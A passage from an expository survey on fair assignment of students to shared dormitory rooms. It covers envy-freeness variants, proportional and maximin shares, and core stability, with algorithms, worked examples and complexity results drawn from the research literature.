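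They also study a weaker requirement that disregards some envy. Agent i's envy of j is justified only if all of j's roommates would rather have i than j. In identical double rooms, j's roommate and i then form a blocking pair, because each would rather live with the other. In rooms of three with yes-or-no values, an assignment without justified envy always exists and is easy to find. Such an assignment may not exist if values can be 0, 1 or 2, or if they are symmetric but not binary. Justified envy may be a good guide to which complaints will lead to a move, but it seems a poor measure of fairness, because the envy of a student whom nobody likes is never justified.

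### Pareto envy-freeness

Gan and colleagues weaken envy-freeness in another way, by comparing rooms and roommates separately. Agent i Pareto-envies j if taking j's place would give i both a strictly better room and strictly better company. An assignment is Pareto envy-free if nobody Pareto-envies anybody, which means that for every i and j at least one of these holds:

- i's room is worth at least as much to i as j's room.
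- i's roommates are worth at least as much to i as the roommates i would have in j's place.

Every envy-free assignment is Pareto envy-free, since a place that is better in both respects also has a higher total.

The main argument for this definition is that the values of rooms and roommates may have no common scale. If a room's value reflects its rent and a roommate's value reflects friendship, adding them requires a price for friendship. Ordinary envy depends on how the two values are scaled against each other, but Pareto envy does not. The officer needs to know only how each student ranks the rooms and how each student ranks the possible sets of roommates.

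The definition is weak because it doesn't count a student as envious if they have a slightly better room but a much worse roommate, or the reverse. Suppose a student has a room worth 5 to them and a roommate worth 0, while someone else's place offers a room worth 4 and a roommate worth 9. Under additive utility, the student would gain 8 by taking that place, but they have no Pareto envy because their own room is slightly better.

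Pareto envy-freeness is even weaker when students are indifferent between rooms. Gan and colleagues point out that if a student likes all the rooms equally, every assignment passes the test for that student, whoever the roommates are. In the running example, the rooms are identical, so all three pairings are Pareto envy-free. The definition is therefore of no use when the only decision is who lives with whom.

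A natural fix is to count envy whenever the other place is better in one respect and at least as good in the other. Gan and colleagues consider this and a version of ordinary envy-freeness in which each student compares their own place only with the least attractive place in each room. In their example of three friends and a fourth student, no assignment satisfies either definition. The friend who lives with the fourth student could take either place in an equally good room and live with a friend instead.

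### An algorithm for double rooms

Gan and colleagues prove that a Pareto envy-free assignment always exists, and that a fast algorithm can find one, if all rooms are doubles and roommate values come from a friendship graph. The result holds however students value the rooms.

In this setting, a student who lives with a friend already has the best possible roommate, so they cannot Pareto-envy anyone, even if they have the worst room. To avoid Pareto-envy, a student who lives with a non-friend must have a room they like at least as much as every friend's room. Otherwise, they would Pareto-envy the roommate of a friend in a better room.

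The officer therefore begins by pairing as many friends as possible in a maximum matching. If it includes everyone, any pair can go in any room. Otherwise, the officer has to keep the unpaired students' friends out of rooms that the unpaired students would prefer to their own.

To do this, the officer uses the Gallai-Edmonds decomposition, a standard result about matchings. It picks out a set of agents, called a Tutte set in the papers, whom we can call hubs. Without the hubs, the friendship graph falls into separate clusters, and people in different clusters are not friends. Any maximum matching then has three properties:

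- In a cluster with an even number of people, it pairs everyone with someone in the cluster.
- In a cluster with an odd number, it pairs everyone but one person within the cluster.
- It pairs each hub with someone from a different odd cluster.

The time needed to find the hubs grows with the cube of the number of agents.

The officer first places the pairs from the even clusters in any rooms. Each odd cluster has one person left over, the spare. The officer puts the cluster's other members, in their pairs, into the empty rooms that the spare likes least, so the spare will like whatever room they get later at least as much as those.

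Only hubs and spares now remain. A spare's friends all belong to the same cluster or are hubs, and the officer has already dealt with the cluster. Each spare must therefore live with a friend who is a hub or get a room at least as good as every such friend's room.

Hall's theorem gives the condition for pairing every hub with a different spare who is their friend. Every group of hubs must together have at least as many friends among the spares as there are hubs in the group. The maximum matching ensures this at the start. The officer then repeats the first of these steps that applies until everyone has a room.

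| Case | Situation | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two spares have no friends among the remaining hubs | Puts the two spares together in any room |
| 2 | Some group of hubs has exactly as many spare friends as members | Pairs the hubs with those friends, in any rooms |
| 3 | Some group of hubs has exactly one more spare friend than members | Pairs the hubs with all but one of those friends, and puts the pairs in the rooms that the remaining friend likes least |
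| 4 | Every group of hubs has at least two more spare friends than members | Finds two spares with the same favourite among the empty rooms, and puts them in it |

Case 4 always succeeds because there are more spares than empty rooms, so at least two spares must have the same favourite room. With 3 hubs and 5 spares, for example, there are 4 empty rooms. Removing two spares takes at most two friends from any group of hubs, and each group had at least two more than Hall's condition requires, so the condition still holds. It also holds after the other three cases, though in case 3 this depends on the officer having already checked that case 2 does not apply.

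No spare Pareto-envies anyone. Suppose a spare ends up without a friend, and consider a hub who is that spare's friend. If the hub got a room in case 2, the spare would have been one of the friends paired off at the same time, unless the spare already had a room. If the hub got a room in case 3 while the spare was still waiting, the spare was the one left over, and the hub's room was among those the spare liked least. If the spare got a room before the hub, it was in case 4, and the spare had first choice of the empty rooms. In case 1, the spare had no friends among the hubs still waiting.

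### A worked example

Agent 1 is the only friend of agents 2, 3 and 4, so the friendship graph is a star with 1 at the centre. There are two double rooms, East and West. Agents 2 and 3 prefer East, and agent 4 prefers West.

A maximum matching contains only one pair, since every friendship involves agent 1. If the officer puts agents 1 and 2 in East and agents 3 and 4 in West, agent 3 Pareto-envies agent 2, because taking agent 2's place would give agent 3 both a better room and a friend.

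In the algorithm, agent 1 is the only hub. Without agent 1, the others form three clusters of one person each, so 2, 3 and 4 are all spares. The only group of hubs has one member and three spare friends, which is case 4. Agents 2 and 3 have the same favourite room, so they share East. Agent 1 now has exactly one spare friend, agent 4, which is case 2, so they share West.

Agents 1 and 4 each live with a friend. Agents 2 and 3 do not, but both prefer their room to the one where their friend lives. At least one agent in a star like this always has to live without a friend, and the algorithm compensates such agents with the better room.

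The compensation may be too small to remove ordinary envy. If agent 2 values East only half a point more than West, then by taking agent 4's place, agent 2 would lose half a point in room value but gain a friend worth 1. Agent 2 therefore envies agent 4, but does not Pareto-envy anyone.

If agents 1 and 4 are no longer friends, case 3 applies instead. Agent 1 now has two spare friends, 2 and 3. The officer pairs 1 with 2, say, and puts them in West, which agent 3 likes less than East. No hubs are left, so case 1 applies and agents 3 and 4 share East.

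### Speed and dislikes

The second and third cases could be slow to check, because 100 hubs form more than 10^30 groups, but Gan and colleagues avoid checking every group. The officer first provisionally pairs each hub with a different spare friend. Starting with one of these paired spares, the officer collects the hub paired with it, then all of that hub's spare friends, then the hubs paired with those friends, and so on. If the search ends without reaching an unpaired spare, the collected hubs have exactly as many spare friends between them as there are hubs, as case 2 requires. If case 2 does not apply, the officer can look for case 3 by repeating the search with each spare ignored in turn.

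Li and Li note that the algorithm also works when students name people they want to avoid instead of friends. The officer draws a line between any two students who are not enemies and proceeds as before. A student with no enemy as a roommate has the best possible company, and a student who lives with an enemy gets a room at least as good as any non-enemy's. This version could suit first-year students, who may know what they cannot live with before they know whom they like. It requires dislikes to be mutual, which the officer could arrange by treating two students as enemies if either objects to the other.

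### Rooms for three or more

The guarantee fails once rooms hold three people. In Gan and colleagues' counterexample, nine students share three triple rooms. Eight form four pairs of friends, and the ninth has no friends. Everyone agrees which room is best, second best and worst.

Suppose a Pareto envy-free assignment exists. If a student in the best room has a friend, that friend must live there too. Otherwise the friend, who knows nobody else, would gain both a better room and a friend by replacing one of the student's roommates. Since the best room holds three people, it must therefore contain one pair of friends and the loner.

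The other three pairs have to fill two rooms that hold three people each, so at least one pair lives apart. The member of that pair in the worst room would again gain both a better room and a friend by replacing one of their friend's roommates in the second-best room. This contradicts the assumption, so no Pareto envy-free assignment exists.

The same argument works for three rooms of any odd capacity above one, with one loner and everyone else in pairs. These preferences are plausible, since people often want to live with a partner or one close friend, and students often agree about which rooms are good.

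Pareto envy can be unavoidable even when students disagree about which room is better. Gan and colleagues give an example with ten students and two rooms of five. Students 1 to 5 are all friends with each other, and each has one further friend (1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8, 4 with 9 and 5 with 10). Students 1 to 7 prefer room 1, while 8, 9 and 10 prefer room 2. If the five mutual friends all live in room 1, student 6 is in the room they like less, away from their only friend, and Pareto-envies student 2. If all five live in room 2, student 8 is in the same position. Splitting the five between the rooms also always leaves someone with Pareto envy. For example, if three live in room 1 and two in room 2, each of the two in room 2 has at least three friends in the room they prefer and at most two in their own.

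Envy is harder to avoid when rooms differ in size. Li and Li consider a single room and one large room for everybody else, where the students are all friends and all prefer the large room. Whoever gets the single room Pareto-envies all the others, and would still do so if we ignored all but one of the roommates in the large room. Ignoring a fixed number of roommates, as in the "envy-free up to one item" rule for dividing goods, therefore doesn't remove the envy.

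Deciding whether a Pareto envy-free assignment exists is NP-complete when room capacities may differ, even with two rooms and a friendship graph. Gan and colleagues again use the clique problem to prove this. Everyone prefers the larger room, so each student in the smaller one must have at least as many friends there as they could have by moving. The friendships are arranged so that this happens only if the k students in the smaller room are all friends with each other.

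### Open questions and later work

Gan and colleagues could not extend this proof to rooms of equal capacity, and that case still appears to be open. If every room is a triple, for example, a Pareto envy-free assignment may not exist, but no one seems to have found a fast way to check whether one does, or proved that checking is hard.

Most later research studies different questions. Deligkas and colleagues drop the room values and look for types of friendship graph that make ordinary envy-freeness easier to test. One of their algorithms works when every friendship involves at least one of a few well-connected people. It tries each possible way of placing those few, then calculates how many of each kind of remaining person to put in each group.

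*Fairness and Stability for Shared Resource Allocation Problems*, by Fang, Fang and colleagues, studies agents who care which resource they use and how many people share it, but not who those people are. The resources have no fixed capacity. An envy-free assignment may not exist if agents prefer fewer sharers. If they prefer more, one exists whenever there are two resources or everyone has the same values, but the general case with three or more resources is unsolved.

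Fang and colleagues also weaken envy-freeness by assuming that agents know who shares their own resource but not how the others are divided. An agent's envy then counts only if it would remain under every possible division of the others. An assignment that meets this weaker condition always exists and is easy to find when agents prefer more sharers, but may not exist when they prefer fewer. The assumption seems doubtful for a dormitory, where students can easily find out who lives next door.

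## Proportional shares

A student can also judge an assignment by comparing their utility with a fixed minimum, without looking at anyone else's room. In fair division, the study of how to split goods among people with different tastes, the usual minimum for each of n people is 1/n of the value that person places on all the goods together. An allocation is proportional if everyone gets at least their minimum, by their own valuation.

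A proportional share of one nth has no direct meaning for shared rooms. Suppose 200 students live in 100 double rooms, and one student values every room at 10. The rooms are worth 1,000 to that student in total, so a one-200th share is worth 5. But the student gets 10 in any room, because both occupants enjoy the whole room. Roommates can't be divided like goods either, since each person in a room for four is a roommate to three others at once.

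Gan and colleagues therefore use averages instead. Let n be the number of agents and m the number of rooms. The average room holds n/m agents, so an agent in it has n/m − 1 roommates. Agent i's proportional share is the average room value plus this number of roommates at their average value:

share(i) = (1/m) × (sum of v(i, r) over all rooms r) + (n/m − 1) × (1/(n − 1)) × (sum of w(i, j) over all other agents j).

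The second average divides by n − 1 because nobody can be their own roommate. An assignment is proportional if every agent's utility is at least their share.

When all rooms have the same capacity, the share equals what an agent could expect from a random assignment. This fails when capacities differ, because an agent is more likely to be placed in a large room than in a small one. With one single room and one triple, the formula is based on one roommate, but an agent placed at random has two roommates with probability 3/4, or 1.5 on average.

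A similar difficulty arises in dividing ordinary goods when people also care about what others receive. In *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities*, Aziz and colleagues propose a new minimum for that problem, called the general fair share.

In the running example, the rooms are worth 0 and everyone has one roommate. Each agent values the other three at 3, 2 and 1, so every share is 2. But someone has to live with d, and whoever does gets only 1, so none of the three pairings is proportional. If the officer picked a pairing at random, each agent would get 2 on average.

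### Why envy-freeness does not guarantee the share

A proportional assignment can leave someone envious. A student who values three rooms at 2, 1 and 0, and does not care about roommates, has a proportional share of 1. The middle room gives the student that share, but the student still envies whoever has the best room.

With ordinary goods, the converse does hold, and every envy-free allocation is proportional. A person without envy values their own bundle at least as much as any other. The n bundles together contain all the goods, so that person's bundle must be worth at least 1/n of the total.

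This argument fails for rooms because the value to i of taking j's place never includes the value of living with j. Gan and colleagues give an example with a single room and a triple. Agent 1 values living with agent 4 at a large number T and cares about nothing else, while the other three agents are indifferent to everything. The officer gives agent 4 the single room and puts agents 1, 2 and 3 in the triple. Agent 1 does not envy agent 4, because taking 4's place would mean living alone. Nobody else envies anyone, so the assignment is envy-free. Agent 1's share is T/3, but their utility is 0.

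### The averaging argument

If every room holds at least two people, an agent can live with a friend by taking the place of one of the friend's roommates. Envy-freeness then guarantees part of the agent's proportional share.

Suppose i envies nobody, and consider another room r with capacity c(r). Taking an occupant's place would give i the room and all its other occupants. Across the c(r) places, each occupant is missing exactly once, so the average value of a place in r is

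v(i, r) + (1 − 1/c(r)) × (sum of w(i, k) over the occupants k of r).

Agent i's utility is at least as high as the value of each place, so it is at least as high as this average. The same inequality holds for i's own room, where i gets the full value of all the roommates. Let W be the sum of i's values for all other agents, and let c be the smallest capacity. Averaging over the m rooms gives

u(i) ≥ (average room value) + (1 − 1/c) × W/m.

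The roommate part of i's share is at most W/m, so i gets at least 1 − 1/c of the share. This is half if the smallest room is a double and three quarters if it holds four. If any room is a single, the guarantee is zero, as in the example above.

The bound is much better when all rooms have the same capacity c. The roommate term is then W(c − 1)/n in the inequality and W(c − 1)/(n − 1) in the share, so every agent gets at least 1 − 1/n of their share, or 99.5% with 200 students. Gan and colleagues note that envy-freeness would guarantee the full share if the share were defined with n instead of n − 1 in the denominator.

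An agent who values all the rooms equally and envies nobody does not have even this small shortfall. Their average roommate is worth at least as much to them as the average occupant of any other room, and so at least as much as the average person. An agent who envies nobody can fall short only if a good room makes up for worse roommates.

### How close the bounds are to the worst case

Gan and colleagues give an example of this for equal rooms. One agent values their own room at c − 1 and every other room at 0. Everyone except the agent's roommates is a friend. Moving would bring c − 1 friends and a room worth 0, so the agent would gain nothing. The others will not envy anyone if they like their own rooms enough. With 100 double rooms, the agent's utility is 1 and their share is about 1.005. The agent gets 99.505% of the share, and the bound guarantees 99.5%.

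For unequal rooms, Gan and colleagues use an example with one very large room and many small ones. With ten rooms, the large room has 101 beds and the other nine are doubles. An agent in the large room values each of their 100 roommates at 1 and everyone else at 100. Moving to a double would replace 100 roommates worth 1 each with one worth 100, so the agent is not envious. The agent's utility is 100, which is 57% of their proportional share of about 175.5. With 100 rooms built to the same pattern, the figure is 51%, close to the guaranteed half.

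The share in that guarantee gives the 101-bed room the same weight as each of the other nine rooms. Under a random assignment of the 119 people, this agent would have about 85 roommates on average and an expected value of about 1,369. The agent's value of 100 is only 7% of that. In a dormitory with very unequal rooms, "half the proportional share" may therefore be a much weaker guarantee than it sounds.

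### What Pareto envy-freeness guarantees

Pareto envy-freeness compares rooms and roommates separately, so it cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of their sum. An agent might have a very slightly better room than everyone else and live with the only person who is not a friend. Gan and colleagues look instead for a guarantee about one part or the other. They assume a friendship graph and rooms of equal capacity c, and they require either that all rooms are doubles or that there are only two rooms. In a Pareto envy-free assignment, at least one of these then holds for each agent:

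- The agent's room is in their upper half, meaning that they like it at least as much as m/2 of the other rooms.
- The agent's number of friends in the room is at least (c − 1)/(n − 1) times their total number of friends, rounded to the nearest whole number.

In double rooms, the rounded number is 1 for an agent with at least m friends and 0 for anyone with fewer. If an agent with at least m friends lives with none of them, the friends occupy at least m/2 other rooms. The agent must like their own room at least as much as each of these, or they would Pareto-envy a friend's roommate.

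Suppose there are two rooms and an agent prefers the other one. Pareto envy-freeness then requires that the agent could not live with more friends by taking someone's place there. If the other room contains a non-friend, at least half of the agent's friends already live with the agent. If it contains only friends, all of the agent's current roommates are friends too. In both cases, the agent lives with the required number of friends.

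For double rooms, the result guarantees nothing to most students. In a dormitory with 100 rooms, anyone with fewer than 100 friends has a rounded share of 0 and meets the second condition automatically. The result is more useful if students name people they want to avoid and the officer treats everyone else as a friend. A student with at most 99 enemies among the 199 others then gets either a roommate who is not an enemy or a room in their upper half.

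The guarantee fails with three rooms of three people each. In Gan and colleagues' example, agents 1 to 4 are all friends, 5 and 6 are friends, and 7, 8 and 9 are friends. Everyone ranks the rooms in the same order. Agents 1, 2 and 3 live in the worst room, 4, 5 and 6 in the middle one, and 7, 8 and 9 in the best. Agent 4 has no Pareto envy, because the only better room contains none of agent 4's friends. But agent 4 has three friends, and 2/8 of three is 0.75, which rounds to one friend, while agent 4 lives with none. Agent 4's room is also better than only one of the other two, and the first condition requires at least 1.5.

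Agent 4 at least has the middle room, but an agent can do worse in a larger dormitory. Suppose there are twelve triple rooms, which everyone ranks in the same order. An agent has nine friends, who fill the three worst rooms in groups of three mutual friends. The agent has the fourth-worst room and lives with two people who are friends only with each other. Groups of three mutual friends fill the eight better rooms. Nobody has Pareto envy, even though the agent has a poor room and no friends in it.

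### Shares of friendship without rooms

Deligkas and colleagues define two other shares for a model without room values, in which n agents form k groups whose sizes differ by at most one. An agent's proportional share is 1/k of the total value they place on all the others. Their maximin share is the highest value they could guarantee themselves if they divided everyone into k groups of the permitted sizes and then received the group they value least.

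An agent's worst group is never worth more than the average group, so every proportional partition also gives everyone their maximin share. With yes-or-no friendships, the two shares differ only in rounding. An agent with ten friends and four groups has a proportional share of 2.5, which requires three friends in the agent's group, while the maximin share requires two.

One kth is a stricter standard than the share for rooms, because it ignores the place the agent takes up. Suppose 2k people are all friends and must form pairs, where k is at least 2. One kth of an agent's 2k − 1 friendships is more than 1, but each agent gets only one partner, so no partition is proportional by this standard, although every partition is envy-free. The earlier formula gives a share of exactly 1, which everyone gets.

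Maximin shares can be unrealistic for the same reason. In the running example, agent a could put a and b in one group and c and d in the other. Each group would be worth 3 to a, so a's maximin share is 3, even though a could never share a double room with both c and d. The proportional share, half of 6, is also 3. Both shares are 3 for the other agents too, so either standard would require everyone to live with their favourite, which is impossible.

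A proportional partition may not exist even with three people. Suppose y is friends with x and z, who are not friends with each other, and the officer must divide the three into a pair and a single. The proportional share is 2/2 = 1 for y and 1/2 for each of x and z. Whoever is alone gets 0, which is less than any of these shares. The maximin shares are 1 for y and 0 for x and z, so pairing y with either friend gives everyone at least their maximin share.

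With two groups, a proportional partition is always envy-free, because an agent who has at least half of the total value in their own group cannot get more in the other. This is not always true with three or more groups. For example, when there are three groups, an agent with three friends needs only one of them in their own group, and may envy someone who lives with the other two.

### When these shares are possible

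Even the weaker maximin standard can be impossible to meet with yes-or-no friendships. In an example by Deligkas and colleagues, five agents must form a group of three and a group of two. Two popular agents are friends with everyone, and the other three are friends only with the popular two. Each of the other three agents has a maximin share of 1, so each group must include a popular agent. Each popular agent has a maximin share of 2, but the one in the group of two has only one companion. The same construction works for any larger number of groups.

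If everyone has fewer friends than there are groups, every maximin share is 0, so any partition satisfies the guarantee. This would probably be the usual case in a dormitory with 100 rooms, and the guarantee would not help choose between assignments.

More usefully, Deligkas and colleagues prove that a maximin partition always exists when the friendship graph has no rings. Their algorithm starts from one agent in each connected part of the graph and works outwards. It spreads each agent's friends over the groups as evenly as possible and puts the ones the agent values most in the agent's own group. A later step may move one of these friends, but only into the agent's group. The method also works for groups of unequal sizes, and it is fast if values are additive.

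Deciding whether a proportional partition exists is NP-complete even when the friendships form a single chain. If all friendships in the chain count equally, however, a proportional partition exists exactly when every group has at least two members, because the officer can then cut the chain into consecutive pieces.

The problem is also NP-complete for branching graphs with yes-or-no friendships. An agent with only one friend has a share of 1/k, which is more than 0, so the agent must be in that friend's group. An agent and everyone whose only friend is that agent therefore form a block that cannot be split. Fitting blocks of different sizes into groups of fixed size is the bin packing problem, which is NP-complete.

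An agent's maximin share can also be hard to calculate. With two groups and unequal values, the calculation may require deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two halves of the same length and the same total, which is an NP-complete problem. Deligkas and colleagues use this to show that no fast algorithm can always find a maximin partition when one exists, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm. With yes-or-no friendships, the share is easy to calculate, but they leave open whether a maximin partition is easy to find. They also suggest studying a weaker requirement, proportionality up to one agent. It is not known whether a partition that meets this requirement always exists.

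### Maximin shares when only numbers matter

Fang and colleagues apply the maximin idea to their model, where agents care only about which room they get and how many people are in it. An agent's maximin share is the best outcome they can guarantee themselves if they choose how many people go in each room and then get the occupied room they like least. If agents dislike crowding, an assignment that gives everyone their maximin share always exists, and a fast algorithm finds one.

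The algorithm treats each agent's imagined numbers as limits on how many people may share each room. In an example with five agents and two rooms, the limits for rooms 1 and 2 are 3 and 2 for agent 1, 2 and 3 for agents 2 and 5, 1 and 4 for agent 3, and 4 and 1 for agent 4. The officer fills room 1 starting with the agents who have the highest limits for it, first agent 4 and then agent 1. Agents 2, 3 and 5 all have limits below three for room 1, so they go to room 2, where each accepts at least three people.

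Everyone ends up with a room. If an agent had no room, their limit for each room would be no higher than the number of people already there. Their limits would then add up to at most the number of people with rooms, which is less than the total number of agents. But each agent's limits add up to that total.

If agents like company, each agent's maximin share is the value they get when everyone is in that agent's favourite room. Two agents with different favourite rooms may then be unable to both receive their shares, and deciding whether some assignment gives every agent their share is NP-complete.

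## Stable groups in rooms for three or more

A share protects one person at a time, but several people can also have a complaint together. Suppose four friends live in separate four-person rooms, each with three strangers. The friends would fill one room, and all four would be happier in it.

In double rooms, a complaint like this comes from a blocking pair. Such complaints are harder to act on in larger rooms, because a student cannot move in with friends whose room is full. The student has to exchange places with someone or find enough others to fill a room.

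### The core with a size limit

A group blocks an assignment if it is the right size to fill a room and every member would rather live with the others in the group than stay in their assigned room. An assignment is in the core if no group blocks it. With double rooms, this means there is no blocking pair. Because values are zero or more, without the size limit all the students together could block almost any assignment by demanding one room for everyone.

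Research on the core usually treats the rooms as identical. If the rooms differed, the definition of the core would also have to specify which room a departing group gets.

Li, Micha and colleagues (2023), in *Partitioning Friends Fairly*, describe two ways to understand the core. The first is as a forecast, because a blocking group of students is likely to leave if they can rent a flat together. The second is as a fairness guarantee, which also makes sense when nobody can leave. Their example is a university department that divides student volunteers among campus tours. The volunteers cannot set up their own tour, but every group large enough to fill one can expect to do no worse than if it had its own.

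The weakness that Alcalde pointed out for pairs also applies to the core as a forecast, because a group that wants to room together has no spare room to move into when the dormitory is full. The core is also easy to satisfy in one respect as a guarantee, because a group's complaint fails if even one member would gain nothing.

### Rooms for three

Symmetric values, where any two people value each other equally, guarantee a stable assignment in double rooms but not in rooms for three. If a, b and c share a room, a gets the values of the pairs ab and ac, while b gets those of ab and bc, so the best trio for a may not be the best for b.

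The core can be empty with only six people and two three-person rooms. In one example, a and b are a couple who value each other at 10, and c and e value each other at 5. The pairs ac, bc and cd are worth 4, ad and bd are worth 3, ae and be are worth 2, and every other pair is worth 1. Values are symmetric. There are ten assignments, and a and b live together in four of them.

| Assignment | Blocking group | Their gains |
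|---|---|---|
| abc\|def | c, d and e | c from 8 to 9, d from 2 to 5, e from 2 to 6 |
| cde\|abf | a, b and d | a and b from 11 to 13, d from 5 to 6 |
| abd\|cef | a, b and c | a and b from 13 to 14, c from 6 to 8 |
| abe\|cdf | a, b and c | a and b from 12 to 14, c from 5 to 8 |

The first three assignments form a loop. Agent c leaves the couple to join d and e, d then joins the couple, and the couple replaces d with c.

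In the other six assignments, a and b live apart, and c lives with one of them and with d, e or f. The couple would accept anyone as a third roommate to be together. If c's other roommate is d, e gains by joining the couple, going from 3 to 4. If it is e, d gains, going from 4 to 6. If it is f, c gains, going from 5 to 8. Every assignment therefore has a blocking group.

The core can be empty even when values come from distances. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* describes a model by Arkin and colleagues in which each person is a point in the plane and prefers the two roommates with the smaller total distance from them. With these preferences, a stable assignment into pairs always exists, but Arkin and colleagues found an arrangement of points with no stable assignment into trios. Li and colleagues report that Chen and Roy later proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a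 core assignment exists when values are symmetric and additive.

### An algorithm for friends in threes

McKay and Manlove (2021), in *The Three-Dimensional Stable Roommates Problem with Additively Separable Preferences*, prove that a core assignment for rooms of three always exists if friendships are mutual and all count equally. Their algorithm finds one in time that grows with the cube of the number of people.

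The algorithm first looks for three people who are all friends with each other, gives them a room, and repeats this until no such trio is left. Everyone housed this way has two friends as roommates, which is the maximum, so none of them will ever join a blocking group.

No three of the remaining people are all friends with one another, so a blocking group must be a chain, in which a middle person is friends with both of the others. In the new room, the middle person would have two friends and the others would have one each. For all three to gain, the middle person must have at most one friend in their current room, and the others must have none in theirs.

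The algorithm now considers the remaining people one at a time. It fills rooms only with chains and keeps everyone else waiting. For each new person, it uses the first of these cases that applies:

- The new person has two waiting friends. The three share a room.
- The new person has a waiting friend, who has another waiting friend. The three share a room.
- The new person has a friend at the end of a chain, and that friend also has a waiting friend. These three are a blocking group, so the algorithm has to rearrange some rooms.
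- None of these applies. No group blocks, and the new person waits.

In the third case, suppose the new person is i, the friend is j, and j's waiting friend is w. Agent j lives with k and l, and k is in the middle of their chain. If i, j and w take a room, k and l need a new roommate. If someone else who is waiting is a friend of k or l, that person can take j's place.

Otherwise, the algorithm looks for a friend of l who is at the end of another chain and has a waiting friend, and continues the search from that person's room. The search never visits a room twice, so it must stop. The algorithm then regroups the people along the search path. McKay and Manlove distinguish seven ways the search can end and show how to regroup in each, so that i gets a friend and no group blocks. Once the algorithm has considered everyone, the people still waiting can fill the remaining places in any way.

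The guarantee depends on friendships being mutual. McKay and Manlove describe a ring of five people in which each person values the next person, the one after that, and the previous person at 1. In any core assignment, three of the five share one room and the other two share a second room with an outsider. If fifteen people form three such rings, no core assignment exists, because the outsider must come from another ring. That ring's other four members need at least two more rooms, so the ring would occupy at least three rooms instead of two.

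McKay and Manlove use these rings to prove that the problem is NP-complete for yes-or-no values that need not be mutual. They start from the problem of dividing a group into threes who are all friends, and give each member two companions, with all three valuing each other. There are just enough rings for every companion to end up as an outsider with no friends. Any member with fewer than two friends as roommates would then block with the companions. A core assignment therefore exists only if the original group can be divided into threes who are all friends.

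### When groups may be smaller than the limit

Levinger, Hazon and colleagues (2024), in *Coalition Formation with Bounded Coalition Size*, set only an upper limit on group size, as when friends share cars, so smaller groups can also block. Suppose six people form three pairs of friends. Assigning them to two rooms for three separates at least one pair, but that pair cannot block, because no third person would gain by joining them. If groups may be smaller than three, the two friends can block by forming their own group.

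Levinger and colleagues prove that a core assignment always exists when rooms hold at most three people and friendships are mutual and yes-or-no. Their method starts with everyone alone and groups two or three people together whenever all of them would gain. Each move either increases the number of friends who are together or creates a trio of mutual friends, who never move again, so the process ends.

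Nobody knows whether the core can be empty when the limit is four or more. Levinger and colleagues tried a similar method with a limit of five on more than 100 million random friendship graphs, mostly of 30 people, and always found a core assignment. They had to restart the search only 33 times. This suggests that empty cores are rare, at least for graphs of these kinds, but a carefully built graph could still have one. If friendships can have different strengths, the core can be empty with a limit of three, and deciding whether it is empty is NP-hard for every limit of three or more.

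Under the core, a group can block an assignment only if every member would gain. If a group can also block when some members gain and none lose, four mutual friends with at most three to a room have no stable assignment. One of them always lives alone or with one other person, and would gain by forming a trio in which the others are no worse off. Levinger and colleagues also consider giving the people left behind a veto, so that a group may leave only if none of them loses. Under this rule, a stable assignment always exists and is easy to find.

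### Dividing people into two halves

Li and colleagues instead fix the number of groups, dividing n people into k groups whose sizes differ by at most one. Each person's utility is the number of friends in their group. It is still unknown whether a core assignment always exists in the simplest case, where there are two groups.

They therefore weaken the core by letting a group block only if every member's number of friends would rise by more than a given factor. At factor 2, each member would need more than twice as many friends as now, so someone with one friend would need at least three, and someone with none at least one.

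Li and colleagues prove that no group blocks at factor 2 if the officer chooses the split that separates the fewest pairs of friends. Suppose a group S blocks this split. Let A be the members of S in the first half and B the rest of that half. Define C and D the same way for the second half. Neither A nor C can be empty, because nobody would gain friends by joining a group drawn from a single half.

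Each person in A has more than twice as many friends in S as in their own half. Friends in A count on both sides of this comparison, so the person must have more than twice as many friends in C as in B. Write AC for the number of friendships between A and C, and so on. Adding up over everyone in A gives AC > 2AB. The same argument for C gives AC > 2CD. Taking the average of the two,

AC > AB + CD.

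The present split separates AC + AD + BC + BD pairs of friends. If S formed one half and everyone else the other, the split would separate AB + AD + BC + CD pairs. The second number is smaller because AC is greater than AB + CD. This is a contradiction, since the present split was chosen to separate the fewest pairs.

The proof does not give a practical method, because finding that split is NP-hard. Li and colleagues asked whether a fast algorithm could reach factor 2 another way. Shah and Viswanathan (2026), in *Improved Fair Graph Partitions*, show that it can. The officer first checks whether a connected part of the friendship graph, with no friendships outside it, contains exactly half the people. If so, that part becomes one half. If not, the officer starts from any equal split and swaps two people whenever this reduces the number of separated pairs of friends.

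Suppose a group S blocks the final split at factor 2, and take a member i from one half and a member j from the other. Because i has more than twice as many friends in S as in their own half, i has more friends in the other half than in their own, by at least 1 plus the number of i's friends outside S. The same holds for j. Exchanging i and j would reduce the number of separated pairs by the sum of these two differences, minus 2 if i and j are friends. The sum is at least 2, and no exchange helps, so i and j must be friends and have no friends outside S. This applies to every such i and j, so S is a connected part with no friendships to anyone else, which the officer would have found at the start.

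It is still not known whether an exact core assignment always exists for two halves, but there has been progress. Shah and Viswanathan prove that the split separating the fewest friends achieves a factor of about 1.56 in large groups, and that this split cannot guarantee a better factor. They then improve the factor to 1.52 for groups of at least 240 people. If some group blocks the first split at that factor, the officer makes that group one half and everyone else the other. A computer-assisted proof shows that no group blocks the new split at 1.52. At this factor, a person with one friend in their half needs only two in the blocking group to count as gaining enough.

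An exact answer exists for some friendship graphs. Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Harmonious Balanced Partitioning of a Network of Agents* that people on a square grid can always be split into two halves that are in the core if they are friends only with people at neighbouring points, as when households know only the people next door.

### Three or more groups

With three or more groups, the core can be empty. In Li and colleagues' example, k + 1 people are split into k groups, and they form a ring in which each person is friends with the two people next to them. One group must have two members and the others one each. If the two who share are friends, the remaining people form a chain of at least two, so some two neighbours in it are each alone. If the two who share are not friends, nobody has a friend in their group. Either way, two neighbours could each go from 0 friends to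 1 by forming a group together. Requiring them to improve by some larger factor doesn't prevent this, because any multiple of 0 is 0.

This example shows a weakness in the definition as much as in the assignments. The ring has only one place for a pair, but the core allows every pair to claim it. Li and colleagues recognise that their examples depend on k not dividing n, and ask whether a core assignment always exists when k divides n. It does for rooms of two and, by McKay and Manlove's theorem, for rooms of three. The question appears to be open for larger rooms, and Shah and Viswanathan do not address it.

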